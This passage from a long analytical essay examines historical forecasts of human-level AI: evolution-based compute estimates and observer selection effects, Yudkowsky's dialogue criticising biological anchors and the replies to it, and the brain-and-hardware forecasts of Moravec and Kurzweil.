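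Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation all this would save, and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Those savings would reduce Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶. The first is far beyond any computer, and the last would take an ordinary laptop a few hours. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 could have done about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so anyone who backed evolution then was counting on savings of between 17 and 18 orders of magnitude. That is within Shulman and Bostrom's range, but it means the case for evolution rested mainly on improvements that nobody had yet demonstrated, rather than on nature's success.

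Most of these savings require knowledge, which also undercuts one of evolution's main attractions, that it needs no theory of how minds work. To replace a noisy struggle for survival with a smooth series of intelligence tests, the designer has to know which abilities lead to which others. To shrink the environment, the designer has to know which features of the world intelligence depends on. Friedberg met the same difficulty when dividing his problems into parts, and de Garis when deciding what his modules should do. Evolution can do without a theory given 10⁴¹ FLOP, but with a feasible amount of compute the experimenter has to supply a good deal of theory, much as Turing expected. Someone with that much insight may well have better ways to use it than guiding random mutations.

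### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

All these estimates assume that one run of Earth's history is enough, which Shulman and Bostrom question. Intelligence might be so hard to evolve that only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces it. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as we do. Because beings who can ask the question exist only where evolution succeeded, we may learn very little from our own existence about how often it fails, a problem known as an observation selection effect. If success were that rare, a programmer would expect to simulate 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, which would take 10¹⁰⁴¹ FLOP.

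Philosophers dispute how far our existence counts as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the main positions with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in one of those ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so you should be about 99% sure of heads. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more people. Tails is then a hundred times likelier than heads before you see your room number, and seeing the number brings the odds back to even.

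The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh this effect. The assumption also implies that we should be certain the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we gave that any chance to begin with. Many people find this hard to accept. The self-sampling assumption avoids these results, but under it we cannot tell from our existence alone whether intelligence evolves easily or is nearly impossible to evolve.

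Other species matter here because our existence guarantees only that intelligence arose in our own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and elephants also use tools. These abilities evolved more than once, so they probably did not require extraordinary luck, at least once that wormlike ancestor existed.

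The evidence from those animals has two gaps. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, before the animals' lineages split, in which case all of them would share any luck involved. Also, only one lineage is known to have reached human-level intelligence, and an octopus's brain may work in a way that could never be extended to that level. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, the biological record is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But the record rules out many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, so evolution remains some evidence that human-level AI is feasible.

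Erdil tried to express the correction in FLOP, using the economist Robin Hanson's model of how rarely civilisations arise. He estimated that the correction was at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10⁴⁷ FLOP. He argued that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last ten million years. Both answers depend heavily on Hanson's model, which nobody can check against other inhabited planets because none are known.

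The selection effect weakens the case for evolution as a method much more than the case for machine intelligence in general. The human brain exists and runs on about 20 watts, however unlikely its evolution was. That fact was all that researchers needed if they hoped to imitate the way brains learn, but those who hoped to repeat the evolutionary search also needed it to have been reasonably likely to succeed.

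## The view that only a cheaper method, not which one, could be foreseen

Rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computation, and Eliezer Yudkowsky infers that researchers will find a much more efficient route to human-level AI long before computers can do it. The same premise can also support the opposite forecast, that human-level AI must wait for those computers. He thinks people could have foreseen that a more efficient method would come first, but that only a few specialists could have foreseen which method, and almost nobody when.

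Yudkowsky made this case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a fictional dialogue from December 2021. In a scene set around 2006, a character called "Somebody on the Internet" adds up the operations performed by all brains before modern humans, gets 10⁴³, and concludes that human-level AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky says in a note that he remembers the figure only as 10 to the power of forty-something. In a scene set in 2020, another character, "OpenPhil", presents Cotra's forecast, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned.

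Yudkowsky invented the OpenPhil speaker, so its concessions are not evidence of what Cotra or her colleagues believed. Where the speaker should explain how Cotra's model fits the earlier history of AI, Yudkowsky writes only that he cannot predict the answer. The speaker's objections to him are more useful, because he thought them good enough to write down.

### From accumulating knowledge to a falling cost

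The OpenPhil character grants that 10⁴³ was too high, because evolutionary search takes more compute than gradient descent, but asks whether anyone could have known this without hindsight. Yudkowsky replies that he dismissed the figure as absurdly large when he first saw it. Asked whether he had already foreseen gradient descent, he answers "Ha! No." His reasons for rejecting the figure therefore can't depend on knowing what would replace evolution.

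He begins by claiming that knowledge of how to build minds accumulates. Researchers occasionally forget a technique, but mostly they keep the old ones and add new ones.

Yudkowsky then argues that more knowledge lowers the computation needed for a given result. If we listed every known way to build a mind and the computation each requires, a sensible builder would choose the one that requires the least. Adding a method to the list can lower that minimum or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. This is close to arithmetic, but it shows only that the minimum will not rise. To show that it will fall, Yudkowsky also needs methods that use less computation to exist and people to look for them. The second condition is easy to grant, because researchers and companies want results sooner and for less money.

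Yudkowsky argues from the inefficiency of biology that methods needing less computation exist. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel much of what a chip could do sequentially. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not true in general. He also estimates that the brain's computing is roughly half a million times less energy-efficient than the physical limit. One reader objected that cells copy DNA using close to the theoretical minimum energy, and that neurons give up speed to save power. Another replied that using little energy is different from needing few computations, which is what the dispute is about.

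The second reader was right, but these facts concern the resources needed to run a brain, while the 10⁴³ figure is for the resources needed to find one. The waste that Shulman and Bostrom found in the search itself better supports Yudkowsky's view.

His remaining premise is that repeating evolution is what a builder does with almost no knowledge. He says its main attraction was that it required no idea of how to design a mind. So 10⁴³ is roughly the computation needed when repeating evolution is the only known method, and later discoveries can only reduce it. Anyone who treated 10⁴³ as a middle estimate, as likely to be too low as too high, made an error they could have noticed in 2006.

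The size of the estimate makes this view more persuasive. The fastest supercomputer of 2006 could perform about 10²² operations in a year. Reaching the estimated 10⁴³ would take about 70 doublings, or 105 years if computing power doubled every 18 months. A forecaster who expected AI to come from evolutionary search had to believe that a century of research would find no method that needed less computation. If the estimate had been 10²⁴, computers would have reached it in about ten years at the same pace, which might well have left no time to find an alternative.

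The conclusion is still very likely but not certain. The 10⁴³ operations cover only brains, not the world they evolved in, and we don't know how lucky evolution was. If every idea that needed less computation had failed, a builder might have ended up using more.

We also have little evidence that Yudkowsky reasoned this way at the time. He described his 2006 reaction from memory fifteen years later, and Fischhoff's experiments give us reason to distrust such memories. Turing's hope of outpacing natural selection is better documented, since he published it in 1950 as a forecast of direction and gave a reason for it.

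### Why only a few people could name the method

In Yudkowsky's view, predicting the jump to gradient descent in particular required a "Thielian secret", named after the investor Peter Thiel, who uses "secret" to mean an important truth that most people do not yet know or accept. A handful of leading neural-network researchers may have had one, because they knew where their field was going a few years before everyone else. Other people could expect that a more efficient method than evolution would be found, but they had no way of telling which one.

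He supports this by describing AI in 1988. Programmers would write a search procedure for chess, perhaps adjust the relative values of knights and bishops, and run it. Hardly anyone imagined using millions of times more computation to train a system than to run it. Neural networks worked with about three layers, but in deeper ones the gradient shrank towards zero or grew out of control as backpropagation carried it from layer to layer.

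Even a firm belief in learning from data would not have led people to the right method. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of how customers would rate films, and released a very large set of ratings. The leading entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models, including nearest-neighbour methods, which rely on similar cases, matrix factorisation, regression and small networks called restricted Boltzmann machines. An engineer today would wonder why the team did not train one big model instead. Yudkowsky answers that nobody then had a standard way to turn much more computation into better results.

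The example supports Yudkowsky a little less than he suggests. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a neural network, and people train it by following an estimate of a gradient, so the winning mixture already contained a modest version of the method that later took over. Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had published their technique for training deeper networks in 2006, as Yudkowsky mentions. The facts were therefore in print, but few people judged that this one ingredient would surpass all the others.

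Yudkowsky does think outsiders could have guessed early on that support vector machines would never produce human-level AI, because extra computation soon stopped improving them. Any method that succeeded would have to keep improving as it received more computation. This test would have eliminated some contenders, but it would not have been enough to identify the winner. For example, Koza's genetic programming had also improved as computers grew faster.

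### Twenty watts and a moving balance

Yudkowsky's second objection to the 10⁴³ figure is one he makes to every forecast based on biology. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that brains and AI will use computation just as differently, and that the comparison seems more reasonable for computation only because we know less about how a brain uses it.

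Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a reply to the comparison later that month. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI systems had steadily improved as they used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at around an insect's power consumption, and were only now approaching the brain's. He thought computation showed that kind of pattern, and he saw more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's use of computation than its use of power. This is a good answer. Watts are a poor guide because they have not tracked machines' abilities, not because they are a biological quantity, and computation has tracked those abilities fairly well.

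Yudkowsky offers a compromise to readers who insist on using biology. He asks them to imagine a scale that runs from the computation needed to evolve brains to the computation needed to run a single brain. In 1960 people knew so little that, given an unlimited computer, their quickest way to human-level AI might have been a huge evolutionary tournament among programs, using 10⁴³ operations. By 2021 they knew about gradient descent, which he credits with moving the requirement ten orders of magnitude towards the single-brain end. He expects further knowledge to move it further.

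The lower end of Yudkowsky's scale needs a definition, because running a brain is measured in FLOP per second, while evolution's 10⁴³ FLOP is a total. Cotra's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a brain's first 32 years is a natural choice. The scale then spans 19 orders of magnitude, and moving ten down from evolution gives 10³³ FLOP, slightly past the middle. Training a large model in 2026 takes roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, which is much nearer to one lifetime than to evolution. This fits the movement Yudkowsky predicted, however close one thinks such models are to human level.

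He did not much trust the picture himself. He called it a clever argument for people who would make the mistake of relying on biology anyway. For a limit, he preferred to imagine a textbook from the future that explained how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

### The replies, and a point Yudkowsky concedes

Karnofsky's main complaint was that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim Cotra did not make. In her report, Cotra considers that AI may come by some other route, and argues that by the time people can afford the expensive route, somebody will plausibly have succeeded by that one or a cheaper one. Karnofsky therefore treats the estimate as a soft upper bound, which the computation required will probably not exceed. He agreed that 10⁴³ would be a bad middle estimate, but could not see how it was irrelevant, since people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution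 did. He even suspected that the person Yudkowsky remembered from 2006 had meant it as an upper bound.

A commenter on Karnofsky's reply used simple arithmetic to show how such a bound can be informative. Suppose we know only that today's computation is too little for human-level AI and that evolution's would be enough. If the two are 20 orders of magnitude apart, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of them, each tenfold increase has a 5% chance of being the one that suffices. If they are 40 apart, the chance is 2.5%. Another commenter objected that a neural network's performance might level off regardless of how much computation evolution would take. Any particular network's might, but the 5% covers every method that people might discover. The calculation estimates how likely it is that some method will work as computation grows, but not which one, so someone in 2006 could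 have made it without having heard of gradient descent.

Cotra, however, only partly adopted the upper-bound reading. She thought that methods needing less compute made her dates too late, but that other distortions made them too early, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. On that point, Yudkowsky's criticism does apply to what she wrote.

Karnofsky also thought it a mistake to confidently expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had always been among the approaches that received the most attention, even as they went in and out of fashion. He was writing about the future, but the same history helps show how hard the method would have been to guess in the past. A forecaster in 1990 had only a handful of serious candidates to choose from, which makes a correct guess less remarkable.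 Still, being one of five or six contenders did not make neural networks the likely winner. The forecaster would also have had to predict how they would be trained, since researchers were using evolution as well as gradient descent.

Yudkowsky had been arguing both that Cotra's imagined route to AI would probably fail and that her forecast was too late. His OpenPhil character objects that these claims conflict. If the route would work with about as much computation as she estimates, then her estimate is an upper limit, and discoveries of more efficient methods will probably bring AI sooner. If the route might not work, AI could need more computation than that, and the estimate isn't predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes "there's some justice to that". He now holds that very little about when AI will arrive can be learned from the biological estimate, and that, separately, his own view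 of the field makes the 2050s seem too late. He does not explain that view in enough detail for anyone to check it, and he declines to name a median date.

The concession weakens Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's forecast more than his criticism of the older figure. Evolution is known to have produced intelligence once, which is some reason to treat the computation it used as a rough ceiling. In 2020 nobody had shown that gradient descent on a brain-sized network would do the same. But Yudkowsky also says of the 10⁴³ estimate that "It's just not a relevant fact". This contradicts his argument that the estimate is predictably too high, since that would make it relevant as a ceiling.

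The OpenPhil character then asks what the same reasoning would have implied in 1988, when Moravec used the computing power of the brain to forecast human-level machines for about 2010. If engineers would surely find a better way than biology's, should Yudkowsky have told Moravec to expect such machines even sooner? Yudkowsky gives the objection some weight and admits that he once thought along those lines; as a young man he had a T-shirt painted with the words "Singularity 2005". He now answers that a forecast of more efficient methods gives no date unless one also knows how fast the necessary knowledge will come. This seems right, and it limits the value of foreseeing the direction, because a person could have been sure in 1988 that a more efficient method than evolution was coming and still have been wrong by decades about when.

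Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in a comment, after noting that he had only skimmed the post. He argued that anyone who claims a forecasting method has never worked should compare it with the available alternatives. He thought forecasts based on biology had done relatively well, and found Moravec's 1988 view more reasonable than Yudkowsky's view ten years later. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, replied that people can usefully explain what is wrong with a method before they have a complete replacement. Both can be right, since Yudkowsky can show that 10⁴³ was a bad middle estimate without offering a rival number. But the dialogue's subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works", is a claim about a track record, and he doesn't compare that record with any other method's.

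The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Cotra's model already allowed for a shift towards methods that need less computation. Her estimates range from the computation of one lifetime to that of all evolution, with nearly all the probability in between, and move towards the low end as methods improve. He did think the shift was too slow. Her model halves the required computation every two to three years, which seemed to him to describe ordinary progress and leave out the really important ideas that arrive about once a decade. He therefore wanted to correct the model, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to discard it. Kokotajlo also found it hard to believe that AI in 2040 would still consist of large networks trained by gradient descent, so he and Yudkowsky agreed that another change of method was likely.

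### Yudkowsky's own predictions

Yudkowsky's writing from 2008 suggests that he did not foresee that the method would be deep learning. In one blog post he complained that neural networks had failed to produce real AI for 30 years and that people were still selling them as a revolution, though he added that this history alone did not justify any particular conclusion. Elsewhere he wrote "I'm no fan of neurons", and compared a network trained by backpropagation to a voodoo doll, which resembles its victim only on the surface. He suggested that the performance of brains might be due entirely to the selection that had shaped them, and not at all to their being made of neurons.

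His defenders reply that he was attacking bad arguments for neural networks, and that his deeper worry was safety. A book chapter he wrote the same year gives them some support. In it, he lists neural networks and evolutionary programming among the most powerful techniques of the day, and warns that the world might end up with mature, effective methods that nobody can make safe. But he does not rank one above the other, and his writing would not have led a reader in 2008 to expect gradient-trained networks to take over.

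Some defenders add that he would have kept quiet about a promising method to avoid speeding up its development. If so, he could have published a cryptographic hash of his prediction, a code that would have kept the text secret but let him prove later what it said. Without such evidence, a secret forecast cannot count in his favour.

This record weakens Yudkowsky's standing as a forecaster but supports his thesis. He had thought about AI for years and followed the arguments about neural networks, but he did not predict that deep learning would prevail. If he is typical of well-informed people outside the specialist laboratories, the method was hard to foresee.

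The dialogue contains two predictions about methods. One concerns mixture-of-experts, a design that saves computation by dividing a network into many parts and using only a few of them on each piece of input. Yudkowsky offered it as an example of how training might become cheaper, but said he did not expect it to succeed and would not have mentioned it if he had thought it promising. He was right that something would make training cheaper, but wrong about mixture-of-experts, which many leading models have since adopted. DeepSeek-V3, for example, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each fragment of text.

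The other prediction was about size. Yudkowsky suspected that the exact design of the GPT models, enlarged to the scale of a brain and trained with the methods of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it would behave as GPT-4 would, "but not much better". This is hard to score because GPT-4 did not yet exist. Nobody has run the exact experiment either, because it would need a network of about 300 trillion parameters and developers have since changed their designs and training methods. But the same broad approach has produced models well beyond GPT-4, so the general idea behind his suspicion was wrong. In a public talk in 2023, Yudkowsky guessed that AI smarter than humanity was between zero and two breakthroughs away, each about as big as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

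*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's forecasts, finds that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. This is a reason to judge the dialogue's argument on its premises and give little weight to his confidence in it.

In a December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky repeated his charge that the foundation had reached bad timelines by invalid reasoning, and invited readers to correct him. In a related online argument, one participant agreed that people deserve credit for correct predictions made in advance, but did not count it as further evidence when they said afterwards that the answer had been obvious. Another compared the case to a published proof that turns out to have a counterexample. Mathematicians then go back and find the faulty step, which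 anyone could have seen from the start.

The comparison fits the 10⁴³ estimate fairly well. Treating the compute needed by the method that uses the least knowledge as a middle estimate was a mistake in reasoning that a careful reader could have found without new data. The comparison does not fit gradient descent, because examining the evolution estimate more carefully would not have revealed which method was coming.

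### No new paradigm by 2026

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky also expected that if human-level AI took until 2040 or so, something would displace or greatly change gradient descent, just as gradient descent had displaced ideas that required more computation. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that no such shift had occurred. Performance had mostly continued to improve predictably with scale. The nearest thing to a break came around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation to work out each answer, but Alexander did not think this was the kind of shift he had understood Yudkowsky to be predicting.

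Yudkowsky's premise that knowledge reduces the computation needed did much better. Cotra had expected improved algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Alexander reports an estimate of about 3 times a year, based on data that the research group Epoch collected between 2020 and 2025. Over five years, the first rate would make training less than 4 times as efficient, and the second about 240 times. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how quickly researchers cut the computation needed to match AlexNet. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few large efficiency gains left, and progress at the frontier was much faster. She had said that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

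So researchers gained a great deal of new knowledge, in the form of improvements to gradient-trained networks. It differed from the kind Yudkowsky had valued in 2008, when he hoped for designs whose builders understood how they worked. Researchers learned to train large networks well without understanding much of what went on inside them. The dialogue partly acknowledges this, noting that deep learning reduced the need for programmers' knowledge and used far more computation than earlier AI. Yudkowsky's premise holds if "knowledge of how to build minds" includes knowledge of how to train them, but not if the phrase means a theory of thinking.

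Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument that the 2050s were too late a date. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or it would be slow enough for someone to invent something better first. The first seems to be coming true, but the argument did not depend on knowing which would happen. Similarly, expecting a method that needed less computation than evolution did not depend on knowing about gradient descent.

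In 2020 Cotra assumed that large networks trained by gradient descent would continue to lead, and for the next six years they did. She forecast the method correctly without knowing any secret, but she was predicting that the current leader would stay ahead. The same rule would have favoured expert systems in 1985 and kernel methods in 2006. It works in most years but fails when a field changes its method, so her success does not show that an outsider could have foreseen the change to deep learning.

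## The view that computing trends and the brain pointed to neural networks

Some writers think that an outsider could have picked out neural networks decades before they succeeded by looking at the brain. The brain is a network of simple connected units, and a child acquires most of its skills within a few years, without rerunning evolution. A large artificial network that learns should therefore become capable once computers approach the brain's capacity. The price of computing has fallen for a century, so anyone can extend the trend to estimate when that will happen. If the argument works, it contradicts Yudkowsky's view that outsiders could foresee neither the method nor the date.

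The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument from the brain in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he wrote that somebody would more likely than not build a machine before 2000 that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. He thought it would probably do a great many things in parallel and contain a vast artificial neural network. His reasons came from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that neurons that are active together strengthen their connections and form groups.

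Good gave a date and a reason for his suggestion, and he singled out neural networks from their rivals. He did not foresee that people would train them by gradient descent. Under Hebb's rule, a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, whereas backpropagation adjusts each connection according to how it contributed to an error in the network's output. Good's date was also at least 25 years too early.

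### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec did the most to use the brain to predict when intelligent machines would arrive. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that their arrival is "paced by the growth of computing power". He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that he came to this view in the early 1970s, when a mainframe proved far too slow for even basic stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

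To estimate how much computing a mind needs, Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job of detecting edges and motion. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the sum. The retina sends about a million edge and motion detections down the optic nerve for each image, and processes about ten images a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so

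10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling up the retina's 10⁹ instructions per second by volume gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) had started from the same retina figure but scaled it up by the number of neurons, and reached 10¹³.

Scaling up from the retina is the weak step. Moravec's 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would lower the answer to 10¹². Moravec preferred to scale by volume because one neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty with fewer, and evolution would favour getting the most computation out of each cubic centimetre. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked why abilities should follow computing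 speed at all, since many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, not speed. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of neurons, warned that the retina is a flat and highly optimised structure that may not represent the rest of the brain. He roughly estimated that 10¹⁶ signals pass between columns of cells in the cortex per second.

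So defensible methods gave estimates from 10¹² to 10¹⁶. This spread matters less than it seems to because the price of computing falls exponentially. Moravec's trend in the early 1990s was a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, and at that pace a tenfold error moves the expected date of brain-sized computers by less than seven years. The whole range moves it by about 27 years, so a forecaster could still tell whether to expect them within a lifetime or in the distant future.

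Moravec also thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so a machine with a third or a three-hundredth of the brain's power would have fitted the estimate just as well.

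### 2010, 2028 or 2040

Later readers have credited Moravec with three different dates for human-level AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character named after him predicts it for about 2010. Jacob Cannell, a programmer and essayist who defends the argument from the brain, puts Moravec's date at 2028. The writer Gwern Branwen puts it at roughly 2040 in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026).

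Most of the differing dates attributed to Moravec can be traced to his own texts. In *Mind Children*, he projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010 if the trend continued, and that a $1,000 personal computer would have the same power by 2030. A caption puts human equivalence forty years away, which explains why some readers give the date as 2028. He allowed longer for the robots themselves. In the book's opening sentence, which Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1988, he wrote that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038.

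| Written | Brain, in operations per second | When the computing power would exist | When machines would match people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | about 1984, with an Apollo-sized effort | no separate date |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | about 2000, with the effort that weapons laboratories received | no separate date |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 | common by 2038 |
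| 1991 | 10¹³ | before 2041 | 2030 to 2040 |
| 1998–1999 | 10¹⁴ | home computers before 2030 | 2040 |

The 1991 dates come from *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991), and the last one comes from *Robot* (Moravec 1999), which predicts that machines will surpass people by 2050. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* made a slightly more cautious forecast, that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. His forecasts slipped by decades between 1974 and 1988, mostly because he gave up hope of a giant government project. After that they hardly changed, even though he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, because computers had begun to improve faster than he had assumed.

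Moravec left the gap between the supercomputer and the robot deliberately. He argued in 1998 that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human being when millions of inexpensive real ones were available, and that artificial minds would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000. This was a mistake, since companies now spend far more than twenty million dollars on training a single model. The reason is in the same paper. Moravec noticed that a robot's learning, unlike an animal's, can be copied, and he expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, to process big training sets and send the results to every robot. A very expensive computer can pay for itself if a million customers share one training run.

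The hardware forecast held up well. Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second, a result Moravec reported in 2004. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* puts that milestone in 2008, several years too late. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for $699 in 2017 also passed 10¹³, well before 2030. Branwen calls the price forecast remarkably accurate. Carl Shulman credits hardware with much of the progress in AI and has defended Moravec's general approach. The forecast date for human-level robots is still more than a decade away.

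The inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at similar dates from quite different numbers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain. He took $2,000 worth of neural-network chips from 1997, which did about 2 × 10⁹ calculations per second, and assumed their speed would double every year. After 23 doublings, they would reach about the brain's speed in 2020. In 2005 he lowered his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶ and expected a machine to pass Turing's test by 2029.

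Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 figure, and he reached a slightly earlier date for cheap hardware only because he assumed much faster growth, so their agreement does little to confirm either forecast. Kurzweil's price forecast was also less accurate than Moravec's. A leading consumer graphics card of 2020 did about 3.6 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second for $1,500, several hundred times fewer than he predicted, although the gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use.

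### The methods they expected

In 1991 Moravec called neural networks one of the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s, along with expert systems, fuzzy logic and massive parallelism, though he is often grouped with people who foresaw neural networks. He thought each had produced a few simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. Deep learning would later depend on two of these fads, because it runs neural networks on massively parallel chips.

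He expected robots to develop in roughly the order animals had. The first generation, after 2000, would run hand-written programs. The second would choose at each step among alternatives, such as chopping meat with the left or the right hand, each rated by a number for desirability. Programs that detected "pain", such as a collision, would lower the numbers of recent choices, and "pleasure" programs would raise them. A third generation would rehearse its tasks in a simulated world, and a fourth, in the 2030s, would add the reasoning programs that conventional AI had perfected by then.

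Parts of this resemble modern practice. Engineers train robots in simulation, and adjusting choices by reward is the central idea of reinforcement learning. But a signal of pain or pleasure carries little information, as Turing noted in 1950, and the plan includes no way to identify which of a million internal settings caused the bruised elbow. A programmer would have to write the alternatives in advance.

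By 1998 Moravec had seen more evidence for learning. Programs for reading print had once relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but the best now learned everything from examples. Speech recognition had changed in the same way. He concluded that learning would become more important as computers grew, because a large program has more settings than a programmer can adjust. The forecast was good and well reasoned, and it was in print fourteen years before AlexNet. Yet in his replies to Hanson and the other commentators, he said that designs "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much superior for robots, because a robot with a fast processor doesn't have to make do with shallow masses of very slow components, as the brain does.

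So Moravec used the brain to estimate how much computation intelligence needs, but not to choose a method. This was consistent, since the brain can inform such an estimate even if a machine works differently. But it means the best-known forecast based on the brain and hardware is not an example of someone inferring neural networks from the brain.

He confirmed this in a 2026 interview. According to a Chinese digest of it, 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), Moravec thinks that AI is broadly on the course he predicted, but admits one important error, which was to expect advanced AI to consist of modules whose functions people had coded. He did not foresee systems that grow their own structure from data, or that neural networks would so soon be able to pass Turing's test. Hindsight bias would lead him to remember having predicted these developments, so his admission deserves some trust,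 and his writings of the 1990s support it.

Kurzweil gave neural networks a larger role, though he did not choose them over evolution. His 1999 book offered recursive search, neural networks and evolutionary algorithms as three paradigms for building an intelligent machine. He expected engineers to combine them and to copy further designs from scans of the brain. *How to Create a Mind* came out in 2012, a few weeks after AlexNet's victory. In it he favoured hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical technique from speech recognition, rather than neural networks, and proposed tuning the models' design with an evolutionary algorithm.

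### A date without an algorithm

Cheaper computing helps every method that can use more of it, including Deep Blue's search and Koza's evolved programs. In 1974, Moravec himself planned to use the million linked chips as a platform on which to "evolve the algorithms". Anyone looking only at the chart could have extrapolated the same trend and expected it to lead to evolutionary methods.

If machine intelligence had to be evolved from scratch, a brain-sized computer running at 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 30 billion billion years to perform the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimates for evolution. Moravec's dates make sense only if somebody finds a way for machines to learn in something like a lifetime, or if engineers design most of the mind by hand. Moravec relied on engineers, and described their work as repeating evolution by trial and error. In 1998 he argued that this was feasible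 because natural evolution had needed no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including the failures. That number is hard to defend, since by Cotra's middle estimate about a thousand times that many nematodes are alive at any one moment.

Yudkowsky's complaint that hardware is only one of three things that determine the date is therefore fair, though Moravec's record shows that hardware trends can still narrow the date a good deal. Hardware helps predict which method will succeed only when there is also some reason to think that a particular way of learning will work.

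### Cannell's universal learning machine

In 2015, Cannell argued that the brain runs a powerful and fairly simple general learning algorithm, and that its abilities come mostly from applying this algorithm on a large scale. He thought deep learning was converging on the same solution and would reach human-level intelligence after it matched the brain's computing power.

Moravec's 1998 paper gives the idea some support by comparing the information in genomes and brains. An insect's genome has a few hundred million bits, enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons. The human genome has only a few billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain holds more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome. The genome cannot specify all of that, so much of it must come from growth by simple rules and from experience.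 Cannell adds that the human brain has the same main parts as other primate brains, but larger, and that there was little time for new ones to evolve after the human line split off. On this evidence, human intelligence looks more like the result of size and long training than of special design.

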